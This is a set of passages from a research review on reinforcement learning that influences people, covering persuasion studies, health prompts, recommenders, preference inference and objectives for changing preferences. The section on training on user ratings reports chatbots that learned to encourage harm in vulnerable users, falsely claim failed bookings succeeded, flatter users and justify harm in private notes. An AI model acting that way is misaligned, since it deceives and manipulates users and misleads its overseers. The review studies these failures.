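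The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Rewarding a learner only for changing opinions would therefore encourage it to make more claims but do little to encourage checking them.

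In the last experiment, each of 2,888 people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the same charity as in the hindsight study. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

In these experiments, the researchers gave existing models written instructions and did not use offline RL. For the donation task, they told the models to present concrete facts about what a gift achieves. They did not examine how the companies had originally trained the models. Designers can now get a persuasive AI fundraiser by writing a prompt.

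Offline RL may help more over many conversations with the same person than in a single one. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. They did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last. A system trained on long-term outcomes could learn when to return to a subject and what to say next.

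Hackenburg and colleagues already have the data needed for offline RL in thousands of persuasive conversations, each with a measured change in opinion or a donation. The conversations provide the states and actions, and the measured outcomes provide the rewards. They published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest, partly to protect personal data and partly because others could use the transcripts to train persuasion models.

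### Choosing how to give advice

An adviser can help someone get today's decision right or help her learn to decide alone. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate policies for these two goals. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time. For each question, the policy chose one of four actions:

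- Give no help.
- Show an explanation without a recommendation.
- Show a recommendation with an explanation.
- Offer a button that reveals both.

The records came from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions while the researchers varied the form of help nearly at random, so an adviser's habits could not distort the results the way they did in the example of the coach who mostly reminded motivated people. The state included which of four concepts the question tested, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far, and the person's need for cognition, a measure of how inclined someone is to make a mental effort. With 64 possible states and four forms of help, the 3,408 recorded questions gave an average of about 13 examples of each combination.

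The reward combined two results:

$$r=(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,d$$

*p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answer a question on the same concept correctly without help. The accuracy policy used λ = 0 and ignored future rewards. The learning policy used λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

The researchers tested the policies on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people with the accuracy policy answered more questions correctly than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition got 75% right with the accuracy policy. The AI alone would have got 71%, and people alone got 59%.

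However, the policy used information about whether the AI's recommendation was correct, which a real adviser would not have. It mostly showed correct recommendations and withheld incorrect ones. Since each question had only two answers, a system with that information could have recommended the other answer whenever the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the design is unrealistic. A system that had to estimate its own chance of being wrong would probably help less.

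The policy also used a habit the researchers had not known about. In the original records, people with a low need for cognition pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it to them was almost the same as giving no help. The policy sometimes did this when the AI was wrong.

The learning policy was much less successful. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy policy, but no more than people who always saw recommendations. In the larger second experiment, learning did not differ significantly between the policies. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21.

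The two goals conflicted because the learning policy reduced accuracy among people with a high need for cognition in the first experiment and in both groups in the second, where neither group learned measurably more. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested a policy that weighted both goals equally. It did about as well as each specialised policy on that policy's own goal, though this is a weak result for learning because none of the trained policies stood out on learning.

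### When to send a health prompt

A health app has a simpler choice than an adviser because it only decides whether to send a prompt now. Successive versions of HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests physical activity, combine offline and online learning.

In the first study, 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. When a participant was available, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6. The researchers used the participant's step count over the next 30 minutes as the outcome. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) used these records to estimate how other policies would perform, such as sending suggestions only when people were at home or at work, without trying those policies on anyone.

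*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes the second study, which was designed to follow people with raised blood pressure for 90 days. Each participant chose up to five times a day when the app could send a suggestion. The researchers used the first study's records to select useful variables, build a simulator and set the system's initial estimates of when suggestions work. The system then learned online from each participant's responses.

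The system used a method called Thompson sampling, which sends a suggestion with a probability equal to the estimated probability that it will help. Suppose the system estimates that a suggestion adds 50 steps, with a standard error of 50. The chance that the true effect is positive is then 84%, so the system sends the suggestion 84% of the time. If more data reduce the standard error to 20, it sends the suggestion 99% of the time. Because the choice is still partly random, the system keeps collecting data that can correct a mistaken estimate.

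Comparing the two studies would not show whether this personal learning helped, because the participants differed in health and the first study used Jawbone trackers while the second used Fitbits. A fair test would randomly assign similar people to the learning system or to suggestions sent at a fixed rate.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey that uses HeartSteps as its main example, argues that designers should keep alternating between online learning and offline analysis, because each new participant provides little data at first, people differ, and models of their behaviour are incomplete. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) points out that earlier versions of the simulator ignored the questionnaires people filled in at the start, and proposes to keep updating the model as new data arrive.

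*Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used only offline RL, with months of step counts and repeated health measurements from All of Us, a large American research programme. An action is a whole pattern of daily steps over a period, and the goal is to reduce the risk of heart and metabolic disease. The learned policy generally recommends more steps and a steadier routine, adjusted for factors such as age and blood pressure.

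This policy covers what people should do, but not how to get them to do it. The All of Us volunteers wore trackers in daily life without being sent prompts, so their records can't show whether a recommendation would change how much someone walks. Hidden causes are also a concern, since an illness may both reduce walking and worsen later health measurements. A designer could use such a policy to set a target, but would still need an experiment like HeartSteps to learn which prompts help people reach it.

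### Learning from what people watch and click

Recommendation platforms have far more records than any of these studies. Each time a platform suggests a video, it can store the data it had about the person (the state), the video it showed (the action) and whether the person watched it, which can be used to define the reward. But the logs only contain reactions to videos the previous recommender chose.

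In 2019, engineers at YouTube published a method for learning from such logs when there are millions of videos to choose from. It uses importance weighting, but applies only the weight for the current suggestion instead of multiplying the weights of a long series of suggestions. This makes the estimates less variable but introduces some bias.

A second correction allows for the fact that people see several videos at once. If the policy makes *K* independent choices and picks a video with probability π each time, the video appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)<sup>*K*</sup>. The training signal for that video is multiplied by the rate at which this probability grows with π:

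$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With ten choices, the multiplier is about 9.1 for a video with π at 0.01 and about 0.4 for one with π at 0.3. Raising π further does little for a video that will almost certainly appear, so the policy can shift probability to other videos. The engineers tested the method in simulation and in live experiments on YouTube.

A 2019 publication does not show what YouTube or any other platform uses now. Companies describe selected parts of their systems, and outsiders can rarely see the full reward or how far ahead a system plans. Those details determine whether a recommender only predicts the next click or can also get more reward by changing what people will want to watch later.

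## Setting the reward when people's behaviour does not show what they value

A reward that everyone can inspect may still be wrong for the people it affects. In the cooking experiments, Hong and colleagues decided which soups would earn double points, and the people who cooked with their first agents did not know about the bonus. The higher scores therefore show that the agents moved people towards the experimenters' reward, but not that the players preferred the result, because nobody had asked them what they wanted.

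This hardly matters in a game, since most players are presumably happy to score more, but it could matter a great deal elsewhere. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with a poor model of people's values can leave them worse off by steering them to do "better" under the wrong objective, citing the hours people waste on social media as an example. They call for agents with proper uncertainty as a crucial next step.

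An agent cannot remove its uncertainty about what people value by studying records of their behaviour. Suppose a cook takes onions in every recorded game. She may like onions, she may not know that tomatoes earn a bonus, or she may be acting from habit. This uncertainty remains even when the designer can predict every move she will make, which distinguishes it from the problem of a hidden cause that makes predictions wrong.

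### What perfect knowledge of behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns that reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. Together they produce her policy:

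$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know π perfectly, so that further records could add nothing. Many pairs of planner and reward still fit. Here are three for the cook who always takes onions:

| Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|
| She likes onions | She picks what she values most |
| She dislikes onions | She picks what she values least |
| She does not care | She takes onions whatever she values |

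The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner outputs that policy when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

An agent that must act without knowing the person's true reward function may do badly. Its regret is the reward it loses by not following the best policy for that function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result that, for every policy, there is some reward function under which the regret is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose the agent must serve onions or tomatoes, and the person values each somewhere between −1 and 1. If it serves onions to someone who values onions at −1 and tomatoes at 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no other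 rule does better.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help to infer what a person values from her behaviour. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. If a pair fits, running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But the absurd explanation that a cook does not care what happens and always acts the way she does takes barely more code than a description of how she acts, so it is close to the simplest one available. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity does not distinguish a cook who likes onions and chooses well from one who dislikes them and chooses badly. An agent that settled on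 the second explanation would try to keep her away from onions.

The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment cited in the paper, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally and label it a conjecture. Their result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

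### Replies to the argument

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. On this reading, a designer can infer preferences only by relying on such assumptions, and will be relying on some even without choosing them.

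Most existing methods assume noisy rationality, the model from the later driving research in which people make random mistakes. This assumption rules out the possibility that the cook always picks what she values least. But under it, a hundred trips to the onions count as strong evidence that she prefers them, even if nobody told her about the bonus. Armstrong and Mindermann see more promise in a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit a person whose errors follow a pattern. That method still assumes people are rational enough for the starting point to be useful.

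The theorem matters in practice because sensible people disagree about ordinary cases, even if few people would take the absurd planners seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles that many people make inconsistently according to standard decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Similarly, one designer may treat the cook's habit as a mistake to correct and another as something she is comfortable with, so they would write different rewards from the same records.

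Asking her also requires an assumption, because her answer is behaviour too and the theorem applies to speech as well as movement. The designer has to assume that she means what she says and knows what she wants. That assumption is usually much easier to defend than a guess about why she walked to the onions. The theorem's practical use is to make designers state the assumption behind each kind of evidence.

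| Evidence | What the designer assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A choice after she learns the relevant fact | She understood and believed it | A strong habit looks like a preference |
| A goal she states | She means it, and it covers the case at hand | She may leave out details or say what seems polite |
| Her later endorsement | Her later view is the one that counts | The system may have helped to produce that view |
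| An action that separates her possible goals | The designer's list includes her real goal | Two different reasons may lead to the same action |

### Telling her about the bonus

The first kind of evidence is easy to collect in the kitchen, where the designer could tell the cook that tomato soup earns double and watch what she does. Suppose the designer starts with even odds that she is uninformed or likes onions. Once told, 90% of uninformed people switch to tomatoes, and so do 20% of people who like onions, because they care about the points too. If she keeps taking onions, the probability that she likes them is

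$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.1}\approx0.89$$

If she switches, the probability that she was uninformed is about 0.82.

These figures depend on the assumed rates of switching. If only half the uninformed people switch, perhaps because the message was confusing, the probability that a cook who stays with onions likes them is just 0.62. The designer can test the message separately, for instance by asking people to repeat it.

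Habit makes the result less clear. If all three explanations start out equally likely and 30% of people acting from habit switch when told, a cook who keeps taking onions after being told likes them with probability 0.50 and is acting from habit with probability 0.44. Telling her almost rules out ignorance but hardly separates liking from habit. Swapping the positions of the onions and tomatoes would help, because someone who has always turned left for ingredients may now pick up tomatoes without minding.

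Giving people information can also be better than steering them. Suppose switching to tomatoes is worth 20 to an uninformed cook, while blocking a cook who likes onions leaves her 30 worse off. If the two kinds of cook are equally likely, blocking everyone leaves them 5 worse off on average. Informing everyone instead gains about 9 on average, even if the onion lovers who switch gain nothing, because anyone who would be worse off can refuse. The kitchen agent cannot speak, so it does not have this option, but most chatbots and health apps do.

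### Stated goals and later endorsement

A stated goal is easy to collect and gives the person some say in what the system does, but it is rarely complete. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give the example of someone who asks a robot for oatmeal. The request leaves open whether to use milk or water and which toppings to prepare. The robot could ask about each detail, but this makes more work for the person it is supposed to help.

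Stated goals are most useful when they conflict with behaviour. If someone asks a health app to get her walking every day and then ignores every prompt, her behaviour suggests she does not want to walk, but her request suggests she wants to and is failing. A reward based only on clicks would count the ignored prompts as evidence that she does not want to walk. Armstrong and Mindermann make the related point that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that someone wanted to fail.

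Later endorsement means asking people, after they have experienced the result, whether they are glad of it. This can detect regret that does not show up in any earlier measure. But the answers arrive late, people who gave up on the system may never reply, and the experience may have changed what people want. A designer can reduce the first two problems by following up with everyone, including those who left. The third requires deciding which preferences should count.

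Even a short delay can change what a rating measures. A rating given right after a conversation reflects how the conversation felt, while one given a month later can also reflect whether the advice worked. Designers are most tempted to use the immediate rating because it is much easier to collect.

### Steering people so that their goals become clear

An agent can also arrange the situation so that a person's next action reveals her goal. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a cook prefers onions or takes whatever is nearest. She would take onions in either case if she were standing beside them, so the agent can arrange for her to stand beside the tomatoes instead. A cook who prefers onions then walks across the kitchen for them 90% of the time, while a cook who takes the nearest thing does so 10% of the time. If both explanations were equally likely at first, seeing her walk across for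 onions once raises the probability that she prefers them to 0.9.

Ghose and colleagues built a robot on this principle. The robot has a list of possible goals and a set of ways in which a person with each goal might act. For any state *s*, it adds up how much the predicted next actions differ between every pair of goals:

$$M(s)=\sum_{i<j}D\left(\bar{\pi}_i(\cdot\mid s),\ \bar{\pi}_j(\cdot\mid s)\right)$$

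Here π̄<sub>i</sub> is the average behaviour of people with goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two sets of predictions differ. When the total is high, the person's next move is informative. The robot looks several moves ahead for such states while trying to advance the task.

In the collaborative test, a person and the robot took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which one. The robot chose steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, which left the person with the specific ones, such as adding sugar where another recipe would need salt. In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if neither partner made a mistake. The table shows how many steps each method added.

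| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards informative states, using the history of moves | 0.70 |
| Seeking the largest immediate gain in information | 7.02 |
| Steering towards informative states, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating beliefs from the person's moves without steering | 11.0 |

The gap is large, but the simulated people followed recipe scripts that matched the robot's model of how people cook. The evidence from real interaction is slight, consisting of two demonstrations in which one of the researchers played the human. The new method added one step to a smoothie and three to a parfait, while the other methods added between seven and ten.

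The method also assumes that the person's goal is on the list and does not change. More importantly, it identifies which meal she is making, but not whether she would choose that meal if she knew more. If a cook makes onion soup because nobody told her about the tomato bonus, the method would correctly identify her goal, and the robot would help her make the soup for half the points she could have earned.

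A robot that learns someone's goal may still work against it. Ghose and colleagues used the same approach in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot steered a hider into places that revealed the hider's plan and then caught it. When a researcher controlled the hider, the robot took 27 steps on average to catch it. A robot that searched at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only chased the hider took 24 steps longer.

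### Training on users' ratings

Ratings are easy to collect, so a designer might use them directly as the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects a chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in the setting about risky actions, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

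| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage gambling, theft or drug use |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
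| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations and used the highest-rated one-sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the model on both with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of answers to the same question. The updated chatbot then produced the conversations for the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

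The booking task shows that ratings can be a poor proxy for what people value even when the users are ordinary. People cannot see whether the booking software returned an error, so they believe a false confirmation and rate it highly. They are disappointed later, when their ratings no longer affect the training.

### How training came to target 2% of users

Williams and colleagues recognised that most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. In the therapy setting, they therefore simulated some vulnerable users, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and others who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

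Some invented ratings explain why. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice at 7 and harmful encouragement at 2, while vulnerable users rate them at 5 and 9. If 2% are vulnerable, the averages are as follows:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 6.96 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 7.04 |

Targeting earns the most reward, so a good enough optimiser will find it. It raises average satisfaction by only 0.08 points, which a company monitoring that average might see as a slight improvement.

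The chatbot needed some clue about which users were vulnerable. In the main experiment, a profile described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the researchers replaced this description with an arbitrary clue, favourite colour, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the profiles and first messages gave no clue, it had to judge from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Removing sensitive fields from a user's profile would therefore not reliably prevent targeting, and errors in targeting would harm people who had never rewarded the behaviour.

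### Safeguards that helped and backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

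They then asked GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a detailed set of principles, one with a five-point harm scale, and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples in training. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter seldom caught this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed.

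The standard tests missed much of the damage even when these remedies weren't used. Training on ratings often left the scores for sycophancy and toxicity about the same, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A general test rarely includes the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour. The developer could look for that behaviour in conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators usually don't have those conversations.

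The chatbot's written reasoning was also a poor guide. When the researchers had it write private notes before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning induced by RL, and they caution that such notes may not describe how the model reached its answer. A system's own statement that it is steering people for their good is therefore weak evidence that it is doing so.

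### One fixed dataset and many rounds

These experiments repeated batch training on fresh ratings rather than learning once from a fixed dataset, which affects how much harm a wrong reward can do. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data*, found that on many benchmark datasets offline RL produces safe policies that perform well even when the reward is zero everywhere or the opposite of the true one.

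One reason may be the penalty in conservative Q-learning, which favours the actions people took. If every reward is zero, only this penalty distinguishes one action from another in the objective, so the policy acts like the people in the records. If they mostly behaved well, so does the policy. This protects people only to the extent that the reward does not affect what the agent does. In the kitchen, relabelled rewards changed the agent's behaviour, so a wrong reward could have changed it too. A designer can check how much the reward matters by training again with every reward set to zero. If the policy hardly changes, the choice of reward had little influence on it.

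Repeated training removes much of this protection, because each policy produces the data used to train the next. Suppose a cautious method can at most triple the frequency of a behaviour in each round of training. A reply that appears in 0.1% of conversations can then reach only 0.3% after one round, but it can reach 73% after six rounds if each round uses fresh conversations from the latest policy. Retraining a system every month on the latest logs is therefore closer to the experiments of Williams and colleagues than to a single run of offline RL, even if each round uses an offline method.

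### What is known about real users

Language models produced the ratings in these experiments, following instructions about how users would react. The experiments show that training can find and exploit users who react that way, but not how common they are. The researchers also concede that some details are unrealistic, such as the booking software failing every time and risky actions always leading to better ratings. They respond that targeting needs only a small minority of susceptible users, which is plausible for therapy-style conversations. The booking problem requires even weaker assumptions about users, since nobody can rate an error they can't see. The researchers also cite a study in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

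Evidence from deployed chatbots is suggestive but inconclusive. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases, as of 2024, of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One company had described training its chatbots for engagement, and published screenshots show one of them behaving similarly to the models in the experiments. However, there are only a few cases, and other differences between the platforms could explain the pattern.

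A clearer case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company wrote the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Tests with a small share of users before the release had suggested that people liked the new version. The update included several other changes, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It also does not show whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, which would require comparing its replies to different kinds of people.

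## Choosing which preferences count when the system can change them

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her some fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a problem that better measurement would not solve, because a designer could know exactly what Alice wanted both times and still not know which wishes the assistant should follow.

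The assistant may also change what Alice wants. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may earn more reward than reminding her to eat well, so the assistant learns to support a diet of fast food, which she comes to enjoy without guilt. Alice would have been horrified by this when she made her first request, but a follow-up survey would find no complaint because it would reach her only after her preferences had changed.

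### A model in which the reward can change

Ordinary RL assumes a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them in a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP):

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle,\qquad (s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim T(\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

*S* and *A* are the usual sets of states and actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. The transition rule *T* gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ. Both depend on the system's action *a*, so the system can change how the person evaluates things. The kitchen agent could change its partner's latent strategy, which affected her actions but not how she would score the result.

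A cognitive state includes beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's current reward function as the one that the best available reward-learning method would produce if a designer applied it to that person now. Alice may therefore have one reward function before lunch and another after it, although few people would say her values had changed. The researchers accept this because current methods cannot reliably separate what people value from their moods and mistakes.

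The reward function R<sub>θ</sub> represents the person's preferences in cognitive state θ, and it can score any event, including one that happens while the person is in a different state. For example, Alice can have a view today about the food she will eat next year. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R<sub>θ</sub> scores every step. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the designer can choose that policy. Otherwise, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and the designer must decide which states' scores count before calling any policy best.

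Treating θ as part of the state would restore a single reward function, but the designer would still have to decide how that function scores a step that Alice likes now but will hate later. The most natural choice is to score each step with the reward function the person has at that time, but this has serious faults.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing for a step turns him back. His two reward functions give these scores:

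| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob is not a conspiracy theorist, and he wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes one. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he later stopped being one. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

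Suppose the designer scores each step with the reward function Bob has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the total over *H* steps the real-time reward:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The first push scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so pushing at every step totals 100(*H* − 2) over *H* steps. Doing nothing totals 10*H*. Over two steps, pushing scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, pushing scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, so converting Bob is the better policy when there are three or more steps.

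Offline RL on a platform's click records has nearly the same objective. It maximizes total clicks, each made by a person in whatever cognitive state they were in at the time. When recommendations change a person's preferences, Q-learning credits the first of those recommendations with the value of the person's later clicks, just as it credited putting a plate on a counter with the value of the soup served later.

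The calculation gives both Bobs' points equal weight. If the converted Bob scored the content at 20 instead of 100, pushing would produce a higher total than not pushing only from the thirteenth step, and at 10 it never would. If present Bob's score were set far below −100 to reflect a strong objection, as a defender of real-time reward might suggest, the converted Bob could raise his own score in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. The researchers compare this to strategic voting.

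Maximising real-time reward can even go against a preference that a person holds both before and after being influenced. In another of their examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore influence her, although both of her reward functions favour leaving her alone.

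### The same numbers with a different story

Most people would probably side with present Bob. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers to describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. Diana does not want to be nudged while she is tired. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, including on days when she is tired and will not want it to.

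Many people would now favour the reward function that the system's action produces. But an objective that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't both leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch.

One objection is that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as the fact that exercise is good for Diana. The researchers agree that their argument depends partly on such gaps, but doubt that a designer could collect every relevant fact and express it as a reward. The argument also depends on judging the two cases differently. Anyone who thinks the trainer should respect tired Diana's wishes can treat her and Bob alike.

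The designer of a fitness app can avoid the problem by choosing an objective that suits exercise. A general assistant is harder to design because it may serve both Bob and Diana.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

As their baseline for measuring influence, Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, π<sub>noop</sub>, which always does nothing. A policy π influences the reward if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through:

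$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\mathrm{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it changes how a person evaluates things. Leaving a plate beside a cook changes what she does, but it would count as influence only if it also changed how she evaluates things. The definition includes accidental side effects and applies whether or not the change is good, so an effective teacher would usually count as influencing students.

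### Eight ways to score a changing person

The researchers compare eight objectives. Besides Bob and Diana, three cases help to tell them apart:

- **The reluctant poet.** Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.
- **Clickbait.** A user who trusts her feed scores clickbait above news. Clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and she then gives lower scores to what the feed shows her.
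- **The career choice.** Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could encourage either. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but both agree with present Taylor that staying stuck would be worst.

| Objective | How it scores each step | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at that step | Leaves Derek alone, since he would be an unhappy poet | Converts Bob over three or more steps |
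| Final reward | By the person's reward function at the end | Shows news instead of clickbait | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | By the person's reward function at the start | Leaves Bob alone | Makes Derek a poet and keeps him one |
| Natural-shift reward | By the reward functions the person would probably have had at that step under inaction | Leaves Bob alone and allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Makes Derek a poet and shows clickbait |
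| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the person's natural changes as they were | Leaves Bob and Derek alone | Never nudges Diana, even if nudging is right |
| Myopic reward | As real-time reward, but ignoring all later steps | Leaves Bob alone | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designer chooses | Protects Bob if the designer chooses his present one | Makes Derek an unhappy poet if the designer chooses his ambition |
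| ParetoUD | By every reward function the person could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | Helps Taylor choose a career | Never nudges Diana |

Final reward seems attractive because people often judge things better in hindsight, but it ignores every objection the person had along the way. It also has a strange result for Derek, because the best policy motivates him to write until the last step and then stops motivating him. This presumably restores his ambition, so when he gives the final score, he approves of all the writing he disliked as a poet.

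Several of these objectives resemble methods already in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare answers after reading them, and the system learns to produce answers they would prefer. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward if each word counts as a step, because the reader judges the answer in the cognitive state that reading it produced. If each whole answer counts as a step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward. The researchers present these matches as approximate, since the matches depend on assumptions that real training only partly meets, such as that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes.

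### Why the original preferences are not a safe choice

Under initial reward, the score ignores any new preferences the person develops, so the system has no direct incentive to change what they want. But it may still do so as a side effect of pursuing their original preferences. For example, Derek's original reward function gives its highest scores to the life of a poet, but living that life makes him dislike it.

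The system then keeps encouraging him, although he now scores each step at −10. It would do the same if he scored each step at −1,000, because its total does not include his current scores. Using initial reward can therefore produce results that are arbitrarily bad as measured by real-time reward.

A system that optimises for the preferences it first learned can also keep a person from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest by chance, it will convert him again. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he will still ask for conspiracy theories.

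The researchers also describe a version of *Overcooked* in which the human player has preferences about her job. Her reward is

$$R_\theta=\Delta_{\text{score}}+\theta\cdot[\text{onion delivered}]+(1-\theta)\cdot[\text{plate delivered}]$$

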